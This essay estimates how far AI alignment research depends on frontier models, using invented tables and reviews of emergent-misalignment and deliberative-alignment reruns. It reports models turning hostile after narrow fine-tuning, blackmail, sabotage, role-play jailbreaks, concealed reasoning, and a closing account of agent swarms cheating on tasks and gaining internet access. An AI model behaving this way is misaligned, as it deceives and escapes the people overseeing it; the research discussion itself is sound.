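With those choices made, let *c*\*ᵢ be the capability of the least capable model that would have established the central result of publication *i*, or 0 if no large pretrained model was necessary. Then

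need share at level *c* = (number of publications with *c*\*ᵢ > *c*) / (total number of publications)

The need share at level *c* is the fraction of results that would disappear if no model above that level existed. It varies with *c*, so it is a curve. The ten papers below and the levels assigned to them are invented. Level 0 means no large pretrained model, 1 means GPT-2, 2 means GPT-3, 3 means the ChatGPT model of 2022, 4 means GPT-4, and 5 means o1.

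| Invented paper | Level needed, same design | Level needed, redesign allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Small agents learn to cheat in a maze | 0 | 0 |
| A tiny transformer learns arithmetic | 0 | 0 |
| Where a model stores facts | 1 | 1 |
| How a model represents dates | 1 | 1 |
| Learning to summarise from human ratings | 2 | 1 |
| Chatbots flatter their users | 3 | 2 |
| Chatbots abandon correct answers | 3 | 3 |
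| Role play defeats a chatbot's refusals | 3 | 3 |
| An agent sabotages a coding task | 4 | 3 |
| A model hides its aim while reasoning | 5 | 4 |

Counting the papers above each level gives two curves:

| Strongest model allowed | Need share, same design | Need share, redesign allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | ████████ 80% | ████████ 80% |
| GPT-2 | ██████ 60% | █████ 50% |
| GPT-3 | █████ 50% | ████ 40% |
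| ChatGPT (2022) | ██ 20% | █ 10% |
| GPT-4 | █ 10% | 0% |
| o1 | 0% | 0% |

The steepest fall, 30 percentage points, comes between GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT model. A single figure would not show this, nor would the forum study's 1 to 4 score, which rates each paper only relative to the frontier at the time.

For a real paper, *c*\* is usually known only within a range. A success at level 3 shows that level 3 was enough. A failure at level 2 shows only that one design failed there, so it sets a firm lower limit under the strict rule but not under the loose one. If the last paper in the list tested only o1, its *c*\* could be anything from 0 to 5. A curve based on real papers therefore needs an upper and a lower version.

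### Five sources of evidence

Tests at several model sizes within one paper come closest to a controlled comparison, because the researchers, data and grading stay the same. They can narrow the range for *c*\* under the original design. However, researchers often tune their prompts and training settings on one main model, so the others may fail for lack of tuning. Effect sizes can also mislead. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained five models to reason about safety rules. The safety score rose by 54.5 points for the smallest model but only 27.7 for the largest, mainly because the largest was safer to begin with.

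Reruns by other teams can show that a weaker model reproduces a known result, and one sound success sets an upper limit on *c*\*. They provide less evidence about whether anyone would have discovered the result using that model. Teams are also less likely to publish reruns that fail, which makes weaker models look more adequate than they are.

The lag between a model's release and a result is a rougher clue. If a result appears two years after the first model that could have produced it, researchers were waiting for something other than capability, such as the idea. A short lag is more ambiguous. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025, and by April both *STAR-1* and *RealSafe-R1* (2025) had used it to apply OpenAI's deliberative alignment to open models. The researchers may have been waiting for a model like R1, or they may equally have been waiting for the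 method, which OpenAI had published only in December 2024.

Changes in output after an API or a set of weights appears can show how much access affected the amount of research. The comparison needs a group whose access did not change:

effect = (change among researchers who gained access) − (change among researchers who already had it)

Suppose outside researchers go from 10 papers a year to 40 after a release, while company researchers go from 20 to 30. The estimated effect is 30 − 10 = 20 papers, if both groups would otherwise have grown by the same number. That assumption is doubtful for early 2023, when LLaMA and the ChatGPT API were released within a week of each other and interest in chatbots was surging. The shift in the forum study's scores that year can't be attributed to either release. Some of the 20 papers may also have replaced other work by the same people, and the calculation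 doesn't show that any of them needed the new model.

Of these sources, only researchers' reports of projects they could not do, such as those in Bucknall and Trager's interviews, cover abandoned work. But someone who gave up on a project rarely knows whether a different design would have worked on the available models.

### Emergent misalignment: above 200 billion parameters, or 3 billion

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows narrow fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues discovered it in early 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. When asked questions unrelated to code, the resulting model recommended crimes and claimed that AI should enslave humans. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026)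 reports that such answers made up 20% of responses to eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they gave interesting results, and 6% of responses to 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reran the experiment on GPT-4o and on twelve open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentence openings. They counted the effect as consistent if the insecure copy was significantly less aligned in each of two training runs. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Among the open models, only Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 showed it consistently. Three others, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, showed it in one of the two runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen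 models with 235 and 397 billion parameters became less aligned after training on insecure code.

When models are trained on insecure code, a reliable effect seems to require more than 200 billion parameters. The failures in smaller models are weaker evidence than the successes in larger ones, because Schreiber and Goldstein trained every model for a single pass of 43 steps and found that the misbehaviour appears late in training. Some of the smaller models might have shown it after more steps.

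Smaller models can, however, show emergent misalignment if researchers change the training data. Later in 2025, Turner and colleagues replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on these datasets and got misaligned answers to about three in ten unrelated prompts. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter model with the financial advice. Results for other small models come second-hand from Schreiber and Goldstein and from *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026).

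| Model | Training data | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% on selected questions, 6% on questions chosen in advance | Betley and colleagues, 2025 |
| Twelve open models, 4–671 billion | Insecure code | Consistent in two, both above 200 billion | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Twelve open models | Reckless medical advice | Present in all twelve | Schreiber and Goldstein |
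| Qwen3-32B | Medical advice | About 42% | Chua and colleagues, 2025 |
| Qwen3-8B | Medical advice | 0–9% | Chua and colleagues, 2025 |
| Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 | Extreme sports | Under 10% | Turner and colleagues, 2025 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Medical, financial, sports | 26.8%, 34.5%, 27.3% | Haseeb and Tahir |

The rates can't be compared closely across rows, because the teams used different questions and graders. Even within one study, Haseeb and Tahir's three models scored 26.8% to 34.5% on 168 prompts but 38.9% to 50.7% on a separate test of nine prompts. Still, the table suggests that the effect depends on more than size, since a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model shows a strong effect while several Llama and Gemma models show a weak one. The definition of *c*\* allows for this variation, because *c*\* depends on whether any model at a given level would do.

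Changing the data also changes the finding a little. Bad medical advice is closer to questions about harming people than insecure code is, so it is less surprising that training on it affects answers to those questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same, and found that the effect was 52.5% weaker on average in code form. Two answers are therefore defensible, depending on which result is considered central: 3 billion parameters were enough to show that narrow harmful training can cause broad misbehaviour, but current evidence suggests that more than 200 billion are needed to show that insecure code reliably makes a model hostile.

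### Deliberative alignment: the method moved down, the headline result did not

OpenAI's paper on o1 is a harder test, because its researchers worked with a new kind of model. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method in four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Show it the relevant safety rules together with a user's request, record its reasoning and answer, then delete the rules from the record.
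3. Fine-tune the model on these records, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them unprompted.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with a reward model that can see the rules, to improve the reasoning.

OpenAI reported that o1 both resisted harmful requests better and refused fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time.

*STAR-1* tested a simpler version, without the reinforcement learning, on open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 wrote reasoning about safety rules for 41,000 harmful requests, and GPT-4o scored the results. Wang, Tu and colleagues kept the best 1,000 and fine-tuned the open models on them. The average safety score of the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 35.8% to 90.3%, and that of the 32-billion-parameter model from 68.4% to 96.1%. The models' general reasoning ability hardly fell.

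OpenAI's o1 improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but the smaller *STAR-1* models did not reproduce the second improvement. Two of them answered only 68.9% of the harmless but suspicious-sounding questions in one test. Extra training examples raised this to 78.1% but lowered their safety score from 94.0% to 90.3%.

*STAR-1* also gives evidence about whether the method needs a reasoning model. Removing the reasoning from the training examples made the reasoning models tested 18.5 points less safe on average. Ordinary chat models instead gained more safety without the reasoning (14.3 points) than with it (10.7 points). The claim that reasoning about rules makes a model safer therefore seems to hold only for models that already reason at length. The method works with small models, but an older chat model might not be suitable, whatever its size.

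Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, varied the teacher model that writes the reasoning student models learn from. The teachers had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and the students 0.5 to 14 billion. The students were tested before and after reinforcement learning, and unsafe habits they had before learning from the teacher persisted in both tests. A larger teacher did not always produce a safer student, but the 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its score on general tests after learning from the smallest teacher.

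Most of these teachers were distilled from the far larger DeepSeek-R1. So were the models in *STAR-1*, and *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) lists three follow-ups that built their datasets for R1-distilled models. The reruns are therefore not very independent of one another. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that OpenAI later used deliberative alignment on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model. This shows that the company thought the method worthwhile at that size, but not how much it helped.

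The decision procedure earlier left the need for a frontier model "unclear" for this paper, but later work allows a more precise verdict. Fine-tuning on reasoning about safety rules can make a 1.5-billion-parameter model much safer if a far stronger model writes the reasoning. Nobody has shown that a weak model can learn from its own reasoning and improve on both kinds of error, as o1 did.

### Hindsight and borrowed capability

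Li and colleagues describe the discovery of emergent misalignment as an accident. The researchers who found it might have missed it if they had been working with a weaker model. Someone who reads 50 answers from a model that misbehaves 20% of the time will see about ten disturbing ones. At 4%, roughly the rate that *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* cites from one later study of misaligned code, they would see two on average and would have a 13% chance of seeing none. A reader who doesn't already know what two odd answers mean could easily dismiss them.

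Reruns on smaller or older models measure only the capability needed to confirm a result. The capability needed to discover it is never lower and may be much higher. A partial check is to search older work for signs that someone had noticed the phenomenon on a weaker model before the famous result. If nobody had, despite years of experiments on such models, the discovery may have depended on the stronger model or on luck.

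Stronger models can also contribute by supplying data. Rao and colleagues point out that Claude or GPT-4o wrote the medical, financial and sports datasets. The 3-billion-parameter result thus depends on a large model as well as the small one under study. If a ban covered both the models studied and the models that supply data, the result would not show that 3 billion parameters were enough.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) raised the related worry that earlier experiments might have been "distilling misalignment" from one model into another. To avoid this, they trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded bad advice but gave no examples to copy. Broad misalignment still appeared, so copying can't be the whole explanation. But the grader was a prompted language model, so a stronger model may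 still have helped.

In the same paper, fine-tuning on natural human text instead of model-written data produced broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The small-model reruns may work partly because their data is clean, consistent and written by a capable model.

A rerun should therefore report the capability of both the model under study and the strongest model that contributed to the experiment, including any model used for writing data, grading or teaching. In Haseeb and Tahir's experiment, the model under study has 3 billion parameters, and the strongest contributing model is at least as capable as GPT-4o or Claude, depending on the dataset.

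### A protocol for rerunning 50 papers

No existing study has rerun a random sample of alignment papers on weaker models. One could work as follows:

1. **Sample.** Draw 50 papers at random from the empirical publications that used a large pretrained model. Set aside any whose claim is about one named model and count them separately.
2. **Fix the claim.** Two readers write down each central result independently, agree on one sentence, and ask the original researchers to confirm it. They publish the sentences before any rerun starts.
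3. **Repeat the original.** Run the experiment on the original model first. If it fails there, or the developer has retired the model, a failure on a smaller one means nothing, and the paper counts as untestable.
4. **Go down the ladder.** Choose four levels, for example 1, 8, 30 and 70 billion parameters, with models from two families at each. Start at 8 billion, then move down after a success and up after a failure. This takes two or three levels per paper instead of four.
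5. **Add an older model.** Repeat the test on a model released at least a year before the original experiment, because a small recent model may have learned from a large one.
6. **Allow a limited redesign.** Where the same design fails, give a researcher 40 hours to change the prompts, data or training. Record the results separately, and note every use of a stronger model.

A rerun succeeds if the effect has the same direction as the original, has a 95% interval that excludes zero, is at least half as large as in step 3, and appears in at least two of three runs with different random seeds. The one-half threshold is a convention, so the team should also report the curve with thresholds of one quarter and the full effect. Anyone who redesigns an experiment should choose the final version on one set of questions and test it on another, because with 20 useless redesigns, each with a 5% chance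 of a false success, there is a 64% chance that at least one seems to work.

Experiments on fine-tuning also need a matched control. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to eight open-weight models and 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with harmless answers. They also measured coherence and general ability, so that a damaged model would not be mistaken for a misaligned one. Researchers also need to check automatic grades by hand. In Li and colleagues' study, human and machine scores correlated at only about 0.6.

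The computing needed would vary widely. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on the *STAR-1* data took 45 minutes on eight mid-range graphics cards. Evaluation can take more computing than training. Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items and drew ten answers to each open-ended prompt, which can mean about 32,000 answers per model, each graded by two judges. Experiments with agents, or on models of several hundred billion parameters, would need even more.

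Labour would probably be the largest expense. If every paper needed the full 40 hours of redesign, the total would be 2,000 hours, about one person's working year, plus the time spent repairing old code. AI agents could now do much of this work. At the rate of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, roughly $22 an hour, 2,000 hours would cost about $45,000. However, the agents would know the published results, so they would have the same hindsight as a person.

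Fifty papers would be enough to find the steep part of the curve, but too few to estimate precisely what share of papers needed a frontier model. If 5 of the 50 failed on every weaker model, the 95% Wilson interval for that share would run from 4% to 21%. If the true share were only 3%, a sample of 50 would have a 22% chance of containing no such papers.

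## What the share shows about dependence on AI progress

Three public statements from early 2023 set out the main positions in the dispute. They appeared within weeks of the release of LLaMA and the ChatGPT API, before most of the research that a count would now cover, so at least some of their predictions can be checked against the published record.

### What Anthropic, Altman and Yudkowsky claimed

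Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the fullest case that safety research needs frontier models. The company grants that effective experiments on smaller models are conceivable, but doesn't believe that is the situation, because large models differ from small ones in kind. It adds four more specific reasons, and each predicts something different about publications:

| Anthropic's reason | What publications should look like if it is right |
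|---|---|
| The most serious problems may arise only in near-human-level systems | Some topics stay out of experimental reach until a new model arrives, and papers follow soon after |
| Many safety methods, such as debate between AIs, work only on large models | The same method fails on smaller ones |
| Researchers need to know how methods change as models grow | Papers test a range of sizes, up to the largest |
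| Only large models can supply compelling evidence that large models are dangerous | Demonstrations use the leading models of the day |

The 2026 forum study tests the first two reasons better than the last two. It gave *Agentic Misalignment* a 3 because weaker models also resorted to blackmail. But researchers who want to show that the leading models blackmail people have to run those models, even if weaker ones do the same. The low number of 4s therefore counts against the claims about new problems and methods more than against those about scale and evidence.

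Anthropic also says in a footnote that API access isn't enough, since interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning require a company to develop models itself. The early record supports only the first point. None of the 44 alignment or interpretability papers that Bucknall and Trager collected relied on an API alone, but 17 used open-source models that someone else had built.

Altman's claim, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, is looser. He wrote that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, that they are correlated, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. If he is right, the best work will tend to use stronger models, which is roughly what the forum study found for highly cited papers. But this doesn't imply that the work would have been impossible without them, since a company that always has access to its strongest model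 will probably use it for its best work of any kind. Altman also wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise, which is possible only if the two can advance at different rates.

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that capabilities were running "vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment. He noted that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities and thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. The essay does not claim that alignment research can do without large models, though people sometimes read it that way. Capabilities could be far ahead of alignment even if every alignment paper used a large model. His position implies that the gap will widen, but a count of papers can't measure the gap, because a field can publish far more papers, as AI safety has, without getting much closer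 to a solution.

All three camps have said more since. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. That view fits the first row of the table because it places the worst problems in models that researchers can't yet study.

At an OpenAI event in April 2026, Altman joined a discussion that assumed progress was still accelerating. By September, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was arguing for a slowdown (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*). In *An Alien Mind*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Pachocki as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling when necessary, and that people can steer which capabilities advance. If they can, safety research could depend on progress in some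 capabilities and not others.

Yudkowsky wrote in his *Time* essay that human extinction was the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like current conditions. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), his joint statement with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeats that expectation.

### Two fields with the same use share

Imagine two fields that have each published 100 empirical papers, 90 of which used a large pretrained model.

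In one field, the 90 papers test ways to measure how confident a text classifier should be. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Llama because it was already on their machines, and a 50-million-parameter network would have given the same findings. In the other field, the 90 papers study how AI agents conceal sabotage during long coding tasks, which no small model can carry out.

Both fields have a use share of 90%, but the need share is zero for the classifier field and 90% for the sabotage field. The sabotage field's need share can't be higher, because its other ten papers didn't use a large model. If nobody had built large models, the sabotage field would have lost nearly all of its results, while the classifier field would have lost some convenience.

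A high share of papers using large models is therefore weak evidence that alignment research depends on them. Suppose a share above 80% is 95% likely if the research depends on large models, and 80% likely if it doesn't, since most researchers would use them anyway. Someone who began with even odds should raise their probability of dependence only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. A share below 80% would be much stronger evidence, because research that needs large models has to use them, and it would lower the same person's probability to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

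### Why use can grow faster than need

Researchers probably rely on large pretrained models mainly because the models are so readily available. In 2019, a researcher who wanted to sort 5,000 answers into categories trained a small classifier or paid people to do it. Now the same researcher can write a prompt and have the labels by the afternoon, though the claim in the paper may be no different.

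Fashion also affects which models researchers use, but more slowly. Students choose topics that future supervisors and employers will recognise, and a new test of chatbots attracts more readers than the same test of an older system. Reviewers also ask whether a finding holds on a larger model. The researchers then run GPT or Claude and add a row to a table, and the paper counts toward the use share for frontier models even though its central claim was already supported without them.

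Funding can have the same effect. Many safety researchers work for companies that sell models, and a grant that includes free API credits makes a large closed model the cheapest option for the recipient.

Nobody seems to have measured these effects in alignment research, but each should be detectable. If reviewers' demands matter, large models will appear in the final versions of papers whose first preprints lacked them. If availability matters, use of large models will jump after a price cut, while the kinds of claims papers make will stay much the same. Someone compiling the papers could check both by keeping every version of each paper, with dates.

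Convenience has some value for safety. If large models let a team finish three studies in the time that one used to take, losing the models would mean two fewer studies in that time, even if the team could have done any one of the three without them. The need share leaves out this loss of speed. A full account of dependence would also include an estimate of how many results researchers would have reached by a given date without large models.

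### Comparing safety with the rest of computer science

Alignment researchers adopted large models at the same time as almost everyone else in machine learning. About half the papers at four large conferences from 2023 to 2025 focused on LLMs. A rise in the share of alignment research that uses large models is therefore evidence about alignment in particular only where it differs from this wider trend.

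Measuring the departure is harder than subtracting one line from another. In this invented example, safety starts higher and both groups rise:

| | 2021 | 2025 | Change in points | Multiple | Multiple of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 30% | 90% | +60 | 3 | 21 |
| Other papers | 10% | 60% | +50 | 6 | 13.5 |

The share of safety papers using large pretrained models rose faster than the other group's in percentage points, but only half as fast relative to its starting level. Safety also rose faster in odds, the number of papers that use these models divided by the number that don't. Odds are the best of the three measures here because a share that starts at 30% can't rise sixfold without passing 100%. Still, readers need the yearly shares for both groups to judge any of these summaries.

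The comparison papers also have to resemble the safety papers, since alignment now deals mostly with text, while much of machine learning deals with images, robots or pure mathematics. Someone compiling the estimate could match each safety paper with two non-safety papers from the same conference and year that use the same kind of data, and label all three by the same rules. If 90% of the text-based safety papers and 88% of their matches used a large pretrained model, only the difference of two percentage points could be attributed to the focus on safety. Some of that difference could also come from how the corpus defines safety, if the definition favours work on frontier systems.

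A match between the two trends would show that alignment isn't a special case, which would weaken arguments that treat its use of large models as a distinctive benefit of AI progress. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that alignment could do without large models, because two fields can adopt the same tool and both need it, as biology and metallurgy did with the electron microscope.

### Should every publication count the same?

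A single result can matter more than a hundred others. If the few publications that needed a frontier model were also the most valuable, Anthropic could be largely right despite the low count. The weighted share is

weighted need share = Σ *wᵢdᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

where *wᵢ* is the importance of publication *i*, and *dᵢ* is 1 if it needed a frontier model and 0 if not. Suppose 3 of 100 publications did. If each of those is 20 times as important as each of the others, the weighted share is 60 / (60 + 97), or 38%. They would have to be about 32 times as important to make up half of the field's value. That isn't absurd, given how unevenly most fields produce valuable work, but someone has to argue for it case by case.

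Highly cited work needs frontier models more often. Citations are the easiest substitute for importance, but they measure attention, which the choice of model may itself attract. Trišović and colleagues found that papers using models ten times as large had about 1.2 times as many citations. If that held in alignment, papers using models 100 times as large would have 1.44 times as many. If such papers made up half of a corpus, weighting by citations would raise their share from 50% to 59%, even if they were no better than the rest. Benchmarks that everyone has to mention also gain citations quickly.

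Expert judgement has a different weakness, because experts disagree about how much weight research deserves. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies* describes Yudkowsky as regarding everything short of prohibition as meaningless, including red-teaming, interpretability and evaluations. Taken literally, that view gives almost every publication a weight of zero, leaving too little total weight to calculate a share. Experts would also weight reinforcement learning from human feedback very differently. Anthropic regards it as safety research and credits it with making later methods possible, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model using AI feedback based on written principles. Anyone who counts how much later work built on it would therefore give it enormous weight, while others in the field doubt that it was safety research at all and would leave it out.

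The fairest weights would come from raters with different views on pausing AI development, who score each finding without knowing who wrote it or which models it used. Their scores should appear separately, next to the unweighted share. If frontier-dependent work scored higher even among raters who favour a pause, that would be much better evidence than citations.

### Today's small models came from yesterday's frontier

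The best argument against reading too much into a low frontier need share is that non-frontier models are products of frontier research. GPT-2 was at the frontier in February 2019. The forum study counts Llama-2-7B-chat as a non-frontier model, but Meta built it with large-scale pretraining and human feedback, methods that companies had developed on the strongest models of earlier years. Many of the small reasoning models in the reruns of deliberative alignment learned from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. A safety paper that studies any of these models scores 2, but it couldn't exist if capability progress had stopped in 2018.

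An invented set of 100 results from 2025 shows how large the difference can be. Ten needed no large pretrained model and 20 needed one from 2019 or earlier. Another 35 needed one from 2020 to 2022, 25 needed one from 2023, seven needed one from 2024, and only three needed one from 2025 itself. The table shows how many of the 100 would have been impossible if the frontier had stopped earlier:

| Frontier stops at the end of | Results of 2025 lost |
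|---|---|
| 2019 | 70 |
| 2022 | 35 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 3 |

The first and last rows describe the same 100 results, but a reader who looked only at the first would conclude that most alignment research depends on capability progress, and one who looked only at the last would conclude that hardly any does.

This argument refutes the claim that alignment could have got equally far with the models of 2019. It doesn't show that alignment needs *further* progress, because researchers can keep using the models that already exist. They can run downloaded weights for as long as they have the machines, and a developer can keep a closed model in service or bring back a retired one. Past dependence is a reason to be glad of past progress, or at least to give it some credit, but the decision whether to build the next model depends on what that model would add.

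### What a pause would cost safety research

The relevant quantity for a pause is the fraction of future results that would need a model nobody has built yet. Counts of past publications don't measure this fraction. They can only serve as a guide to it, assuming new models will make new research possible at about the same rate as before.

Under that assumption, the invented table gives a rough forecast. Researchers would lose 3 of every 100 results in the first year of a pause, 10 in the second and 35 in the third, because more and more of the work they would otherwise have done would need models that don't exist. At 100 results a year, a three-year pause would prevent 48 of 300 results, or 16%. A low frontier need share is therefore good evidence that a short pause would prevent few results, but almost no evidence about a long one. The forum study concludes that a pause would leave most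 safety research possible, which is reasonable for a pause of about a year.

*AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, warned that a pause would make alignment research worse by limiting experiments to GPT-4-level or weaker models. Later work suggests that research would have suffered, but mainly in a few subfields. A freeze at GPT-4 would have ruled out OpenAI's deliberative alignment of o1 and the Claude agents that beat two researchers at weak-to-strong training. Much interpretability research could have continued, since most of the interpretability papers in one survey studied far weaker models.

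A pause can also add alignment research. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company stop its frontier training, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if its rivals don't follow. With the invented losses, alignment output would have to grow by about 3% to make up for the first year's loss and by 54% to make up for the third year's. Moving capability researchers to alignment could plausibly produce the 3% increase, though they might take time to become useful.

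The effect on alignment research also depends on the type of pause. Yudkowsky's proposal would shut down large computing clusters as well as large training runs. Researchers would then lose access to many existing models, because the biggest ones need a cluster to run, so the shutdown would also disrupt work that relies on models already built. A selective slowdown, which Pachocki's view allows, could keep the lines of development that safety researchers use while stopping others.

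The case for future dependence is strongest for the last models before superintelligence. In *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), Alexander (2026) supports a global pause as the best outcome but wants a fallback in case the race continues, in which safety-minded companies would build up a lead, stop just short of superintelligence, and use the lead to do alignment research with the most advanced models available. If the decisive experiments are possible only on those models, 50 years of work on weaker ones might not replace a few months on them. The published record contains no experiments on such models, so it can neither support nor refute this claim.

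Accepting that claim wouldn't settle whether to race towards them. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) objects that the fallback in practice means accelerating first and working on safety afterwards. Faster progress brings better models to study but leaves less time to study them. Anthropic acknowledged the same trade-off in 2023 when it warned against safety research that speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, treats the ability to restrain development as a separate contribution to safety, alongside research progress and risk evaluation. A pause could therefore be worthwhile even if it slowed safety research, provided it reduced the danger more than the lost research would have.

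A study of how one model misbehaves counts as a loss from a pause in AI progress only to the extent that it would have helped with systems that people go on to build anyway. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts how swarms of AI agents at OpenAI coordinated during the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and gain internet access. No one could have studied that on the models of 2023, which seems to support Anthropic's claim that serious problems arrive only with stronger systems. But no one would have needed to explain the agents' behaviour if they had never been built.
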